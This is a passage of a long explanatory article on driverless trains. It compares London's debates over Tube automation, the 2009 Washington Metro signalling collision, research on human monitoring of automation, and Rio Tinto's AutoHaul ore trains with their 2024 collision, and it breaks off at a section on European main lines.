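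- In August 2022 the long-term settlement, the Department for Transport's *Transport for London* (2022), set no date for converting any line. TfL was to help assess GoA4 and develop the evidence for "a strong case for investment".

Two months later TfL's commissioner, Andy Byford, told the London Assembly that he saw no prospect of driverless Tube trains "in the short and medium term". He thought the money would be far better spent on finishing work on the remaining lines, as Talora reports in *Tfl rules out driverless Tube trains*.

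TfL completed another study in April 2023, this time of GoA4. According to a summary in *The Funding Challenges Preventing the Original Launch Dates for the New Tube*, by the transport blogger clondoner92 (2026), the study found no insurmountable technical or operational barrier. Conversion would take about a decade and would have to coincide with new trains and signalling. TfL would keep a member of staff on every train for the foreseeable future.

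The Independent's *TfL axes plans for driverless trains across London Underground* reports that in November 2024 the current mayor, Sadiq Khan, said the work "shouldn't be progressed any further" because it would cost billions of pounds on each line. Khan had opposed the idea from the start, but he attributes the cost finding to the study led by the Department for Transport, which had wanted driverless trains.

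In May 2026 TfL still had no plans for driverless trains on any line, according to a TfL reply that clondoner92 reproduces. The Piccadilly line's new trains are due to enter service between December 2026 and June 2027, and drivers will operate them by hand because nobody has funded new signalling.

### What the unions say about safety

Most London Tube drivers belong to ASLEF or RMT, which also represents station staff. RMT opposes driverless trains outright. In 2012 its general secretary, Bob Crow, said that "every train must have a driver" and that driverless trains would leave Londoners "riding a daily death trap". In 2021 the union called them "unwanted, unaffordable and unsafe".

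ASLEF made a more detailed case in 2022, when the Office of Rail and Road consulted on its rules for unattended trains. The union agreed with the regulator's general approach and accepted that unattended running might be possible in restricted settings such as airport shuttles or Glasgow's subway. Its main worry was an emergency in a tunnel. At GoA3 and below, somebody on board can react immediately, but the union was unsure how staff would reach or move a GoA4 train.

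ASLEF also objected to control room staff clearing a stopped train remotely. Cameras have faults and blind spots, so the union wanted an authorised person to go and look at what had triggered the alarm. Controllers might otherwise have to respond to an incident, drive a train remotely and assess problems elsewhere on the network at the same time. The union also warned about hackers, and about intruders reaching the locked controls on board.

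These are serious points. The French record of evacuations between stations supports the first, and RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body, raised a similar concern in the same consultation. The recovery teams in Paris are a partial answer, but they take time to arrive.

The best reply to the unions is that a person in the cab may not prevent an accident either. On 26 December 2023 Brian Mitchell, who was 72 and had been drinking, fell onto the Jubilee line track at Stratford station. Four trains, each running automatically with an operator in the cab, struck and killed him. According to Leigh Day's *Coroner warns Transport Secretary and London Mayor automatic tube trains could cause* (2026), a statement by the solicitors for Mitchell's family, the inquest jury found that three of the operators did not realise a man was on the track. One of them mistook him for an inflatable doll.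 The fourth saw him but froze. Accident investigators thought automatic driving might have reduced the first operator's attention, and the coroner concluded that the automatic system had probably contributed to the death.

The accident weakens the claim that a driver keeps the track safe, at least when the driver has little to do except watch. But an unattended train would have hit him too, because the station had no equipment to detect a person on the track. Platform doors or track sensors might have saved him, and either would work with a driver on board.

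The unions' argument is therefore strongest on what happens after a train has stopped, and it supports having a staff member on board more than having a driver at the front. TfL reached much the same conclusion in its business case, which included an attendant who would need fewer qualifications than a driver. By ASLEF's own account, GoA3 would meet its concern about immediate help. Drivers would still lose their present jobs, but that objection is separate from safety.

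### Tunnels and stations

Paris's Line 1 runs in shallow tunnels with both tracks side by side, short distances between stations and mostly straight platforms. London's deep lines run in narrow single-track tubes with no walkway beside the train, and some stations are far apart. In 2022 London's deputy mayor for transport, Seb Dance, said that driverless trains there would need walkways and emergency access points, which would mean "an entire tunnel widening project" (Barnet Post, *TfL rejects driverless trains*, 2022).

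This explains much of why TfL wants to keep somebody on board, but not all of it, because London also has lines that resemble the Paris metro. The District, Circle, Metropolitan and Hammersmith & City lines run in shallow tunnels with two tracks, but TfL thought the case for converting them was the weakest of all. They have a large fleet and many platforms, and some of their tracks carry other kinds of train. Bull points out, for example, that District and Piccadilly trains may have to use the same platform at Turnham Green. The two types of train have doors in different places, so platform doors could fit only one of them.

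The Waterloo & City line is deep but otherwise simple, with two stations, four platforms, five trains and no track shared with other lines. If complexity were the only obstacle to driverless trains, London could have started there. TfL found that converting the line would bring passengers large benefits but still lose money.

The central section of the Elizabeth line, which opened in 2022, has everything an unattended train needs, including new tunnels with walkways, platform doors and modern signalling. The trains still have drivers because they continue onto the main line towards Reading, Heathrow and Shenfield, where a driver is needed.

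### Money and timing

Paris paid for automation when it had to replace most of the equipment anyway. TfL's 2020 estimates were for converting the whole network, including lines whose trains and signalling had many years of use left. TfL reckoned that waiting until the equipment needed replacing would turn conversion from poor value into reasonable value.

London had planned to convert its lines as Paris did. From about 2010 TfL wanted to replace the trains and signalling of four deep lines together, and a 2014 plan proposed full automation with platform doors for the Central and Piccadilly lines. In 2015 the government began to phase out TfL's grant. In 2018 TfL ordered trains for the Piccadilly line and deferred the signalling, which is still unfunded. The 2016 bidding documents had assumed a 40-year contract for that line, ending in 2065. Ordering trains without the rest of the system will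 probably keep drivers on the Piccadilly line for a long time, whatever anyone decides about automation.

Passengers on a converted line gain time and safety. Economists count this as value, but most of it never reaches the operator as cash. The 2023 study found that an incremental upgrade had very high long-term economic value but a negative financial result. RATP expected to recover its investment by running the line until 2039. TfL depended on short-term rescue money from a government that wanted driverless trains but had not offered to pay for them.

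### Did the unions stop it?

In about 2014 the RMT union adopted a policy of fighting the steps that lead to driverless trains, without waiting for the trains themselves, according to Workers' Liberty's *Fully automated trains* (2017). It later threatened strikes when the government had only advertised for consultants to study the idea. Managers may have avoided proposals that they expected to end in a strike, and a business case would show little sign of that.

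But London has no clear example of an affordable, practical scheme that the unions blocked. Even if both unions had agreed to everything in 2020, TfL would still have faced a net cost of £5.6 billion and wanted an attendant on each train in the tunnels. The 2014 Piccadilly plan came closest to being such a scheme, but TfL blames its failure on funding. The unions may have had some effect, but money and timing explain more. Keeping attendants for the tunnels would have removed much of the saving that might have paid for the work.

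Removing drivers would not end strikes either, although politicians often give that as the reason for doing it. Bull notes that DLR attendants, signallers and control-room staff can all strike. Station staff can too, and according to clondoner92, large stations such as King's Cross often need 16 to 19 of them on duty before they may open.

In Paris, those negotiations concerned a funded project on one line and included a list of other jobs for the drivers. London's unions have mostly faced unfunded proposals from politicians who presented automation as a way to weaken unions. Nobody has yet had to find out what terms London's drivers would accept.

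The terms may get harder to offer in London. London Underground has recruited more than 500 drivers in two years, partly for the new Piccadilly trains, according to ASLEF figures in Morning Star's *Union calls for more women to become Tube drivers* (2026). RATP could let older drivers retire as it automated Line 1, but many of London's new recruits will have decades left to work.

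## Washington Metro: fifteen years of manual driving after a signalling failure

When Washington's Metro opened in 1976, its trains ran at GoA2, like those on London's Victoria line. On 22 June 2009, a Red Line train in automatic mode ran into the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the moving train's operator. The equipment that drove the train had worked correctly, but it had followed a speed command that the signalling should never have sent. Metro still switched all its trains to manual driving, and the Red Line stayed manual for fifteen years.

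### How a train disappeared

Metro's ATP locates trains with track circuits, each covering one section of track. A transmitter sends an electrical signal along the rails to a receiver at the other end. When a train enters the section, its wheels short-circuit the signal before it reaches the receiver, a relay drops, and the system treats the section as occupied. A broken wire or a power cut has the same effect, so most faults only stop trains unnecessarily. A fault is dangerous when it feeds the receiver a good signal while a train is standing on the track.

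The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found exactly that fault. Its report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), says a transmitter's amplifier was producing stray pulses. These travelled through the metal equipment rack to the receiver, which registered them as the signal from the rails. The affected section of track was 225 metres long.

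Five days before the accident, a crew had replaced one part of this circuit and raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% to get it working. In later tests, the stray pulses kept the circuit from detecting a train at 55% power, but not at 30% or 60%. The crew noticed the circuit flickering between occupied and vacant with no train there, reported it and went off duty. The maintenance centre opened a work order, but nobody acted on it. Other technicians then ran a routine test by connecting the rails near the transmitter, where the circuit still detected a train. They did not test the middle of the circuit, where detection failed.

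For five days the circuit missed almost every train, without visible harm. Metro's ATP sends speed commands only to sections where it detects a train, and a train that receives no command brakes to a stop. Each undetected train therefore began to slow down, but its momentum carried it into the next section, where the signalling detected it again and it sped up.

On 22 June, train 214 entered the section at about 25 mph, although the signalling allowed 45. Its operator was driving manually, against the rules, and going slowly because of another train ahead. When the speed commands disappeared, the train stopped with its whole length inside the faulty section. Stopping should have made it safe, but the signalling could not detect it there and so could not keep other trains away.

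### Why the operator braked too late

Train 112 was following in automatic mode. At 4:56:41 pm, while the signalling could still detect train 214, it sent train 112 a stop command. The operator told passengers there was a train ahead and they would be moving shortly. At 4:57:20 the command changed to 55 mph, and the train accelerated. It hit train 214 less than fifty seconds later, at about 49 mph.

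The line curves there, and a fence blocks part of the view. In tests with similar trains, investigators found that the operator could have seen part of train 214 from 360 metres away but not the whole of its rear until 143 metres. If she had hit the emergency brake at 143 metres without delay, the trains would still have collided at about 24 mph. With a three-second delay, they would have collided at 44 mph. Investigators found the emergency brake button pressed down, so she did react.

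The NTSB's figures imply that her train needed roughly 180 metres to stop, so she would have had seven or eight seconds after first partly seeing the train ahead in which braking could have prevented the collision. But she would have had to realise that the train ahead was stationary and that her own train was not going to brake for it. She had been a train operator for only a few months, but she regularly drove in the rush hour, when the system often stopped trains behind one another, and everything she had seen that afternoon looked like normal operation.

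### Fifteen years of manual driving

Manual driving did not solve the detection problem. In the manual mode that Metro adopted, the operator controls power and brakes, but the speed limits still come from the track circuits. The NTSB points out that the faulty circuit would have failed to detect a train in either mode.

Under manual driving, an operator had to decide to speed up. This might help because an operator can choose to stay below the permitted speed. Train 214's operator was driving at little more than half of it because he expected to stop soon. At 25 mph, train 112 would have needed only about 45 metres to stop, so a similarly cautious operator could probably have avoided the collision. However, driving slowly was also part of the reason train 214 stopped inside the faulty section.

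The switch to manual driving made sense as a precaution, because in the summer of 2009 Metro did not know how many other circuits might be failing to detect trains. By the end of the year, its technicians had tested 1,482 circuits, about half the network. They found the same kind of stray pulses in 82 of them, and in eight the pulses were strong enough to need correcting.

That explains a few months of manual driving, but not fifteen years. The NTSB's criticism of Metro's operator, the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), probably explains more. The NTSB's findings on the cause included WMATA's failure to maintain and monitor the train control system and its lack of a safety culture. An automatic railway depends on both good maintenance and a safety culture. Randy Clarke, who now runs WMATA, told the Associated Press that the crash had nothing to do with the automatic driving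 system, but acknowledged that it "paralyzed" plans for further automation for many years (ABC News, *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*, 2026).

Manual driving made the service less consistent. FOX 5 DC's *WMATA to vote on budget plan that includes Red Line automation* (2026) reports that, according to Metro officials, operators accelerate and brake unevenly, which contributes to delays. Operators can also stop in the wrong place. Metro told them to stop every train, even a short one, at the marker for the longest trains. This was to prevent them from stopping a long train at the short-train marker, which would leave its last doors outside the station.

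Automatic driving returned to the Red Line in December 2024 and to the other lines in 2025, with an operator still in every cab. Automatic trains have also overrun stations, and in about spring 2025 the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, the regional regulator, raised concerns about the overruns.

### The plan for a driverless Red Line

In April 2026 WMATA's board backed a $913 million plan to upgrade the Red Line so that trains could eventually run with nobody in the cab. ABC News reports that this could happen in 2033 at the earliest, while Washingtonian's *DC's Metro Wants to Install Platform Doors and Run Fully Automated Trains* says the work could finish in 2032. Both dates depend on money WMATA does not yet have. The board has committed funds to develop the project, and WMATA hopes federal grants will help pay for construction.

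WMATA's *Rail Modernization Program* (2026) sets out three steps. Metro would first replace a system of more than 3,500 track circuits with communications-based train control, in which trains report their positions by radio. It would then add platform doors and obstacle sensors, and finally switch to driverless operation. WMATA says each step is worth taking even without the next.

The strongest arguments for the plan concern its first two steps, new signalling and platform doors. The current signalling is 50 years old, and Metro officials say doors would make stations safer and let trains arrive and leave faster. Metro could make both changes and keep operators on board, as in London. Twenty of the line's 27 stations would get doors, according to Hunt Valley Life's *DC's $913M Plan*. A panel of experts from Copenhagen, Honolulu, London and Madrid has recommended that Metro work out the cost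 of doors at all 27. WMATA (2026) told its board in July that the panel also supported aiming for the highest grade of automation. However, one panel member runs signalling programmes for TfL, which has no such plans for London.

The union that represents Metro's operators opposes the plan. Its president, Raymond Jackson, said he learned from the news that Metro was going ahead "without having dialogue with the union", according to FOX 5 DC's *WMATA board approves plan aimed at automating trains*. Clarke replied that "automation doesn't mean less staff", and he expects Metro to need people for maintenance and emergencies. That may reassure operators. But, as in London, keeping the staff would remove much of the saving, so Metro would have to justify the plan on safety, reliability and more frequent trains.

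Driverless running would also need a separate safety certification. Metro would have to show that removing the operator did not remove a useful check, so it matters how useful that check was at Fort Totten.

### What a person watching an automatic system can do

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why watching an automatic system is so difficult. She wrote mainly about process plants, such as chemical works, where computers ran normal operations and people dealt with the rest. Designers often automated tasks because they thought people were unreliable at them, but they left operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Operators also had to watch for rare failures and take over when one happened, both of which people do badly.

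Bainbridge cites wartime and post-war research which found that even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happened. If an alarm is added to alert the operator, somebody still has to notice when the alarm has failed. The computer may also make decisions faster than a person can, using more information. Bainbridge calls monitoring such a computer "an impossible task", because the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

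Taking over is also difficult because manual skills and knowledge of how the process behaves fade without practice. An operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. In manually controlled plants, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who takes over from a computer in an emergency doesn't have that time, and probably needs more skill than usual. Operators get less practice as automation becomes more reliable, so those who oversee the most reliable systems may need the most training.

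Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. She argued that the response must also be automatic if a failure develops within seconds, and that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Where people have to take over, she recommended regular practice on the real controls or in a simulator. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

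A train can usually follow the first piece of advice by stopping. But the failure at Fort Totten was not obvious. The signalling detected nothing wrong in train 112's path, so it did not stop the train.

#### Experiments with train drivers

In *Effects of Supervisory Train Control Technology on Operator Attention*, Marinakos, Sheridan and Multer (2005) tested some of these ideas in a simulated high-speed train. They analysed results from twelve people, mostly students, after excluding one who kept breaking the speed limits. Each participant made three round trips of about 45 minutes. On one trip they drove by hand, on another they set the speed and the train maintained it, and on the third the train controlled both its speed and its brakes. About two equipment faults appeared on the instruments during each trip, and sometimes a car broke down on a level crossing ahead.

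Automation did not make people miss more faults inside the cab. Participants spotted 22 of 27 under full automation, 21 of 27 when driving by hand and 18 of 27 when they set the speed themselves, but these differences were not statistically significant. Detection fell slightly over the trip in all three modes.

When there was a car on a crossing, participants driving by hand stopped farther from it than they did in either automated mode. Marinakos and colleagues think that participants using automation may have seen the car just as early, but then needed time to check their speed and decide how hard to brake. Under full automation, participants knew least about their speed, although they knew more about the train's position and equipment. One described having to "jump from passively driving to actively driving". Three quarters of participants found full automation the most stressful mode,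 even though most also said it was the least work.

The evidence for later stopping is fairly weak. The results pass the usual 5% threshold only if one assumes beforehand that automation could make stopping worse but not better, and the participants were not train drivers.

In *Level of automation*, Spring, McIntosh and colleagues (2012) found a similar problem with a longer task. They trained 40 students to drive a simulated passenger train at one of four levels of automation, from none to autopilot. The hazard was a failed signal, which appeared either in the first ten minutes or after an hour. The researchers measured how far the train was from the hazard when emergency braking began. The autopilot group did worst and was the only one that showed signs of getting worse with time. Participants who drove by hand with signals displayed in the cab tended to do slightly better than those with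 no automation, so adding technology did not always reduce attention.

Professional drivers may cope better, but there is less evidence about them. In *Multi-Sensor Vigilance Detection in Train Drivers*, Bosch, Hoyer and colleagues (2025) had 14 of them complete three automated drives in a simulator, with a 55-minute mental task during the second to tire them. On the third drive they felt sleepier and missed more prompts to confirm that they were alert, but neither change was statistically significant. Because all three drives were automated, the experiment can show signs of tiredness in drivers but not whether automation causes it.

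Together, these experiments support Bainbridge's point about taking over more clearly than her point about watching. The operator at Fort Totten needed to do both within a few seconds.

#### Seeing something the machine does not

Metro operators had stopped in time during an earlier signalling failure. In June 2005, a track circuit in the tunnel between Foggy Bottom and Rosslyn failed to detect a stationary train. The train behind it was running automatically, and the signalling system allowed it to continue. Its operator saw the train ahead, realised his own was not slowing down and stopped about 15 metres short. When the trains moved forward, his stopped in the same faulty section and also went undetected. The next operator used the emergency brake and stopped about six metres short of it.

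Both operators succeeded because they could see a train where the signalling showed an empty track, and they had just enough time to act. The operator at Fort Totten lacked that time because of the curve and the fence. Independent evidence like the sight of a train does not guarantee a correct response, as the accident at Stratford in London showed, but without it a supervisor has no basis for contradicting the machine.

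The screens in Metro's control room used data from the same track circuits that sent speed commands to the trains, so a train that vanished from the signalling could vanish from the screens as well. The software deleted the image of any train that disappeared for more than 30 seconds. It did so without an alarm, because faulty circuits created over 1,000 imaginary trains a week. Controllers also received about 8,000 alarms a week about circuits that seemed to be wrongly occupied or wrongly vacant, which the software cleared after a minute if nobody responded. The NTSB concluded that controllers could not have been expected to know that a collision was coming. Adding more controllers would not have helped, since they would have seen the same false information.

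At Rosslyn, Metro nearly missed even the operators' independent evidence. The first operator reported what he thought was a problem with his speed commands. An engineer working on a different fault learned of the incident about an hour and a half later, when he overheard somebody mention it. He and two colleagues checked the data and found the real cause. Metro then wrote a better test for track circuits, which included the middle of each section, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed after Fort Totten knew about it.

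The engineers also wrote software to detect when a track circuit had lost a train. It used the same circuits as the signalling, but it compared each reading with earlier ones, while the signalling used only the current readings. A four-car train cannot leave one section within three seconds of entering the next, so if the first section shows as vacant sooner than that, its circuit has probably lost the train.

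Engineers ran the software weekly at first, then gave it to the maintenance department and advised running it monthly. Metro had no records that anyone did. The circuit at Fort Totten had been failing for only five days before the collision, so a monthly check could easily have missed it. A continuous check should have found the fault on the first morning, and in July 2009 the NTSB urgently recommended that Metro introduce one.

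## Rio Tinto's driverless ore trains

Main-line trains generally carry drivers. The main exception is a private railway in the Pilbara, a hot and thinly populated region in the north of Western Australia. The mining company Rio Tinto uses it to move iron ore from 16 mines to the coast. A typical train has three locomotives and 240 wagons, is 2.4 km long and weighs about 28,000 tonnes. Since June 2019 Rio Tinto has routinely run these trains with nobody on board, over about 1,700 km of track, using a system it calls AutoHaul.

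Much of the equipment is the same as on a European main line. According to its supplier, Hitachi Rail, AutoHaul was one of the first Australian installations of ETCS Level 2, the version that sends movement authorities by radio, and each locomotive also has ATO. A controller in Perth, 1,500 km away, sets the train's route. Rio Tinto says computers on the train and in Perth then control its speed, keep it apart from other trains and check that level crossings are clear. If a wheel develops a fault or a coupler breaks, the system stops the train.

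The railway is an open line. It has 42 public level crossings and 61 private ones, which give access to farms and public services, according to National Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto's driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*.

### Why the driver could leave an open line

The railway has very few crossings for its length, about one every 16 km counting both public and private ones. Figures in the *Annual Report 2023–2024* (2025) of ONRSR, Australia's rail safety regulator, imply roughly one every 2 km across the country. Rio Tinto could therefore afford to equip each public crossing with cameras and a system that detects obstructions. At the private crossings, it replaced the old gates with new procedures and trained people to follow them.

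Between crossings, the trains have little ability to detect what is ahead. Hitachi Rail's *What's ahead for the study into AI and collision avoidance?* describes a trial, over about 10,000 km of the network, of cameras and sensors that "give eyes" to the trains, which implies that trains in normal service had nothing equivalent. Cameras on the locomotives let staff in Perth see the line, but a person monitoring many trains is a poor substitute for a driver watching the track ahead.

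A lookout is less useful on a train this heavy than on a metro. On 31 December 2023, a truck driver near Bindarrah, in South Australia, noticed a freight train too late to stop and tried to beat it over a level crossing. The crossing's lights and bells were working, and the train was sounding its horn. The truck driver was unhurt, but both train drivers died. A driver or an obstruction detector can do almost nothing about a vehicle that crosses at the last moment. A driverless train does, however, avoid the risk of a driver being killed in the cab.

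Rio Tinto's ore trains also carry no passengers who might panic, faint, or open a door and walk onto the next track. A stopped train can therefore stand in the desert for hours while staff drive out to it, and its controllers avoid most of the emergencies that metro controllers have to manage from a distance.

#### One owner

Rio Tinto runs the track, trains, mines and ports, so it could fit every locomotive with the same equipment and rewrite the operating rules for everyone at once. Its AutoHaul trains never leave the network it equipped for them. London's Elizabeth line has a central section suited to unattended trains, but it needs drivers because its trains continue onto other lines.

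Ownership also improved the business case, because Rio Tinto can ship more ore when its trains save time. Much of the benefit of converting a London line would go to passengers as saved time, which TfL cannot turn into income.

A round trip averages 800 km and takes about 40 hours including loading and unloading, so each train needed several drivers in turn. Rio Tinto says a train typically stopped three times on a journey to change drivers, which added more than an hour. The company also had to take drivers by road to and from trains in remote places. Rio Tinto puts this travel at almost 1.5 million km a year, while Hitachi Rail estimates about one million. Some of AutoHaul's safety benefit comes from keeping people off desert roads and would not carry over to a railway where drivers change at a city station.

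Rio Tinto's public case for AutoHaul, its driverless train system, is mostly about capacity, though wages must have mattered too. Paul reports in *Rio Tinto Plans to Use Driverless Trains to Ship Iron Ore* that delays to AutoHaul cut the company's 2016 output from a planned 350 million tonnes to 330 million. At that year's price of roughly $50 a tonne, the missing ore would have sold for about $1 billion. Rio Tinto could still mine and sell that ore later, so the $1 billion was not a pure loss, but it shows why a mining company might spend heavily to keep its trains moving.

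### Ten years from launch to the first delivery

Rio Tinto launched the project in 2008 and at one point planned to start running trains without drivers in 2015. Software problems contributed to the delay. In a test in October 2017, a train travelled 100 km without a driver for the first time.

Meanwhile, the company was running ordinary ore trains automatically with drivers on board to watch and intervene. By May 2018, automatic trains covered more than 65% of the distance travelled on the network, up from 60% earlier in the year, according to iTnews' *Rio Tinto's autonomous trains get regulatory approval*. Trains later covered 4.5 million km without drivers in about a year, so they had probably also covered millions of kilometres with drivers watching.

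The Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR) gave the approval in that headline. Australian operators need ONRSR's accreditation, which covers particular kinds of operation, and must apply to vary it if they want to operate differently. ONRSR then assesses whether the operator has the competence and capacity to run the new operation safely. Lido Costa, AutoHaul's principal engineer, called getting ONRSR "across the line" one of the project's biggest challenges. Rio Tinto took the regulator's staff on test runs during development, and independent assessors in France, Italy, England and Australia had to sign off on the system's safety.

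The first driverless delivery followed in July 2018, when a train carried ore 280 km from the mine at Tom Price to the port of Cape Lambert. Rio Tinto gradually increased the number of driverless trips, passed one million kilometres by December and declared the system fully operational in June 2019. The company puts the cost of the programme at $940 million.

Running with drivers first was a sensible way to find faults. It tested whether the software could handle gradients, speed limits and signals, and each intervention by a driver pointed to something it could not yet do. But it was a poor test of what happens when a train breaks down with nobody on board, because during the trials a driver was already at the front of the train and could talk to the controller and help with the recovery. Once the drivers had gone, Rio Tinto had to send people to a stranded train while other driverless trains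 were still running nearby. AutoHaul's most serious known failure happened during such an operation.

### What happened to the drivers

In December 2018 Rio Tinto said it did not expect AutoHaul to cause any redundancies in 2019. Costa said in 2023 that "the idea was that no-one would lose their job". Many drivers were near retirement, and some left because the work was changing. By the end, the company's main concern was keeping enough drivers for shunting and for recovering broken-down trains.

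Rio Tinto put some drivers on a team with controllers and maintenance workers to find problems in the system and train their colleagues. Costa thought workers needed to hear about the change from people who understood the job. The company wrote more than 1,000 documents on how to operate and maintain the new system. It trained people shortly before they needed the skills so that they would not forget them.

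This account comes from the engineer in charge, who does not say how many drivers left or on what terms. The drivers' union does not describe a fight over jobs either. The Mining and Energy Union says its members have worked with driverless trains since 2018 and "have embraced automation". Its complaints are about safety, and one is that AutoHaul has made it harder for the remaining drivers to meet the required standards of competence. That fits Bainbridge's warning about fading skills. A driver who used to take loaded trains across the Pilbara every week may now drive mainly when something has gone wrong, at night and under time pressure.

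### The collision of 13 May 2024

Shortly after midnight on 13 May 2024, a loaded driverless train ran into the back of a line of stationary ore wagons about 80 km from Karratha. The collision damaged three locomotives and 22 wagons, but nobody was hurt.

The first reports differed on which train had hit the other. Rio Tinto said an autonomous train had hit stationary wagons. ONRSR said it had received a report that a recovery train had hit the train it was going to rescue. MacNamara (2024), in *Autonomous train derailment under investigation*, quotes both statements without resolving the conflict. A week later, Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024) still described a recovery train hitting a disabled one.

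ONRSR's later annual report describes a collision between "an autonomous train and a loaded standing rake" (a rake is a set of coupled wagons). This matches the company's first account and the union's account a few days later, so the recovery train was almost certainly not the one that crashed.

#### The union's account

The only detailed public account of the collision is the Mining and Energy Union's *A catastrophic failure of safety systems* (2024), published four days later and based on what workers said.

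According to the union, a northbound driverless train broke in two behind the 18th wagon in the Chichester Ranges at 8:05 pm on 12 May. The union blames AutoHaul for applying too much power as the train went over a summit. Drivers came out and took the front part away, which left 222 loaded wagons on the main line. A set of relief locomotives then waited nearby for permission to approach the wagons from the north and couple up.

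At about 12:10 am the crew heard a mayday call warning of a possible collision. Two of them were on the disabled train and four were on the ground within metres of it. The two on board got off. About thirteen minutes later, a second driverless train came from the south and hit the far end of the wagons.

Rio Tinto had said that there were "no people within the vicinity". The Mining and Energy Union called this untrue in its first statement, *Workers lucky to be alive after automated Rio Tinto iron ore* (2024), where it counted five workers rather than six. The length of the train may explain part of the disagreement. If 240 wagons and their locomotives stretch for 2.4 km, 222 wagons are about 2.2 km long, so the crew at the north end were far from the impact. But they were working on the same line of wagons that the second train hit. The union points out that a train can break anywhere along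 its length, and a crew repairing a break near the back would have been in the path of the derailment.

#### The override

Automatic train protection (ATP) keeps trains out of occupied track, but a locomotive sent to recover a stranded train has to enter the track that train occupies. Somebody must therefore authorise an exception and make sure that only the recovery locomotive uses it.

The union says Rio Tinto did this with a command called the "On-Site" override, which the company had recently introduced after an earlier collision at Marandoo, on the same network. The override may be a version of ETCS's similarly named "On Sight" mode, in which a driver enters track that may be occupied and goes slowly enough to stop short of anything there. According to the union, the override was for trains with a driver in control, who had to respond within 30 seconds or the brakes would come on. The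 driver then had to talk to the person in charge of the coupling and stop before reaching the protected area around the crew.

The union believes that controllers in Perth mistakenly sent this command to the loaded driverless train to the south instead of to the relief locomotives to the north. The loaded train then continued into track that ATP would normally have kept it out of, and it had no driver to notice the mistake, call anybody or stop. A supervisor was supposed to check and approve each override, so if the union is right, two people missed the error.

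The union's account is plausible, and it explains how a train could hit wagons whose position everybody knew. At Fort Totten, a stationary train was in danger because the signalling had stopped detecting it, whereas here the signalling may have worked correctly until somebody authorised an exception. But the union is inferring what happened in a control room from what its members saw and heard at the trackside, and its wording is cautious ("we believe", "it appears"). The account also does not explain why nobody stopped the train remotely in the thirteen minutes after the mayday call.

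If the union is right, a human mistake started the accident, but a design decision made the mistake dangerous. The 30-second response was a good safeguard on a train with a driver. On a driverless train, the same command should either have been impossible to send or have stopped the train when nobody responded. The union says the override was never meant for trains in autonomous mode. A simple software check could have enforced that and would have been more reliable than a second person looking at the same screen.

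#### What Rio Tinto and the regulators said

Rio Tinto suspended the override while the investigation continued. It reopened one of its two tracks on the Friday after the collision and the other a day later. A spokesman said the company was confident that its signalling, AutoHaul and operating procedures were safe. The union took the suspension as tacit confirmation of its account. The suspension suggests that Rio Tinto considered the override relevant, but it does not confirm the union's account, because a careful company would suspend any procedure that might have been involved.

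ONRSR first said its enquiries would focus on how the signalling operated and whether people had followed it. By the time of its annual report, it was investigating whether "project change management practices", meaning how Rio Tinto handled changes to the autonomous system, had affected the system's safety. A newly introduced override would be such a change, although the regulator does not mention one. ONRSR also reviewed the company's immediate response and carried out inspections to check that it had taken suitable corrective action.

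More than two years later, no official explanation has been published. ONRSR's *2024-25 Annual Report* gives no outcome for the case, and its list of prosecutions, as of July 2026, includes none for the collision. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates accidents to find their causes rather than to enforce the law, decided not to investigate, according to Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*.

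The ATSB did investigate a slower collision on a neighbouring railway ten weeks earlier. On 2 March 2024, an ore train owned by the mining company BHP, with a driver on board, hit the back of a stationary train in a yard at Port Hedland. ATSB's *Poor quality sleep, stress contributed to early morning low-speed ore train collision* (2024) explains that the driver had been under stress and waking often during rest periods. The public has no independent finding on why the driverless train, which weighed tens of thousands of tonnes, ran into wagons with a crew working on them. After the Yokohama accident, a public report let every other operator check its trains for the same fault. Without such a report on this collision, other railways planning driverless freight trains cannot yet learn much from it.

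The BHP collision also shows that having a driver does not guarantee a safe stop. In December 2019, a freight train hit the back of a loaded grain train at Jumperkine, also in Western Australia, and a rail worker died. Automation protects against driver fatigue, but on Rio Tinto's network it seems to have replaced that risk with a rarer one that arises when people have to intervene in a system designed to run without them.

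### The other derailments

Rio Tinto has had at least three other derailments since 2022:

- On 3 September 2022, 20 wagons at the rear of a driverless train derailed on the line to the Gudai-Darri mine, according to the headlines collected in Mining Monthly's *Australian Transport Safety Bureau* page.
- In June 2023, a derailment closed a line, which reopened with speed restrictions.
- In February 2024, an empty driverless train of about 38 wagons derailed on a section with two tracks, so other trains could keep running, as Engineering News' *Empty Rio Tinto iron ore train derails in Western Australia* reports.

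None of these reports attributes a derailment to automation or rules it out as a cause. Heavy ore trains wear out track, wheels and couplers with or without a driver, and Engineering News notes that BHP and Fortescue, the other big mining companies in the region, have had derailments too.

Automation could still contribute through how the software handles the train. A train 2.4 km long can be climbing at one end and descending at the other, and badly timed power or braking puts great force on the couplers between wagons. The union says trains regularly break apart at the summit where the first train did in May 2024, and blames poor handling. In its first statement, ONRSR mentioned only a mechanical failure. Rio Tinto could test the union's claim by comparing how often couplers broke there before and after the drivers left.

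## European main lines: obstacle detection and safety approval

Rio Tinto's trains run through near-empty desert, so the company could remove the drivers without giving every train a way to detect obstacles on the track. Few European railways have that option. Their trains pass farm crossings, woods and back gardens, and on many lines several companies share the track.

### What runs today

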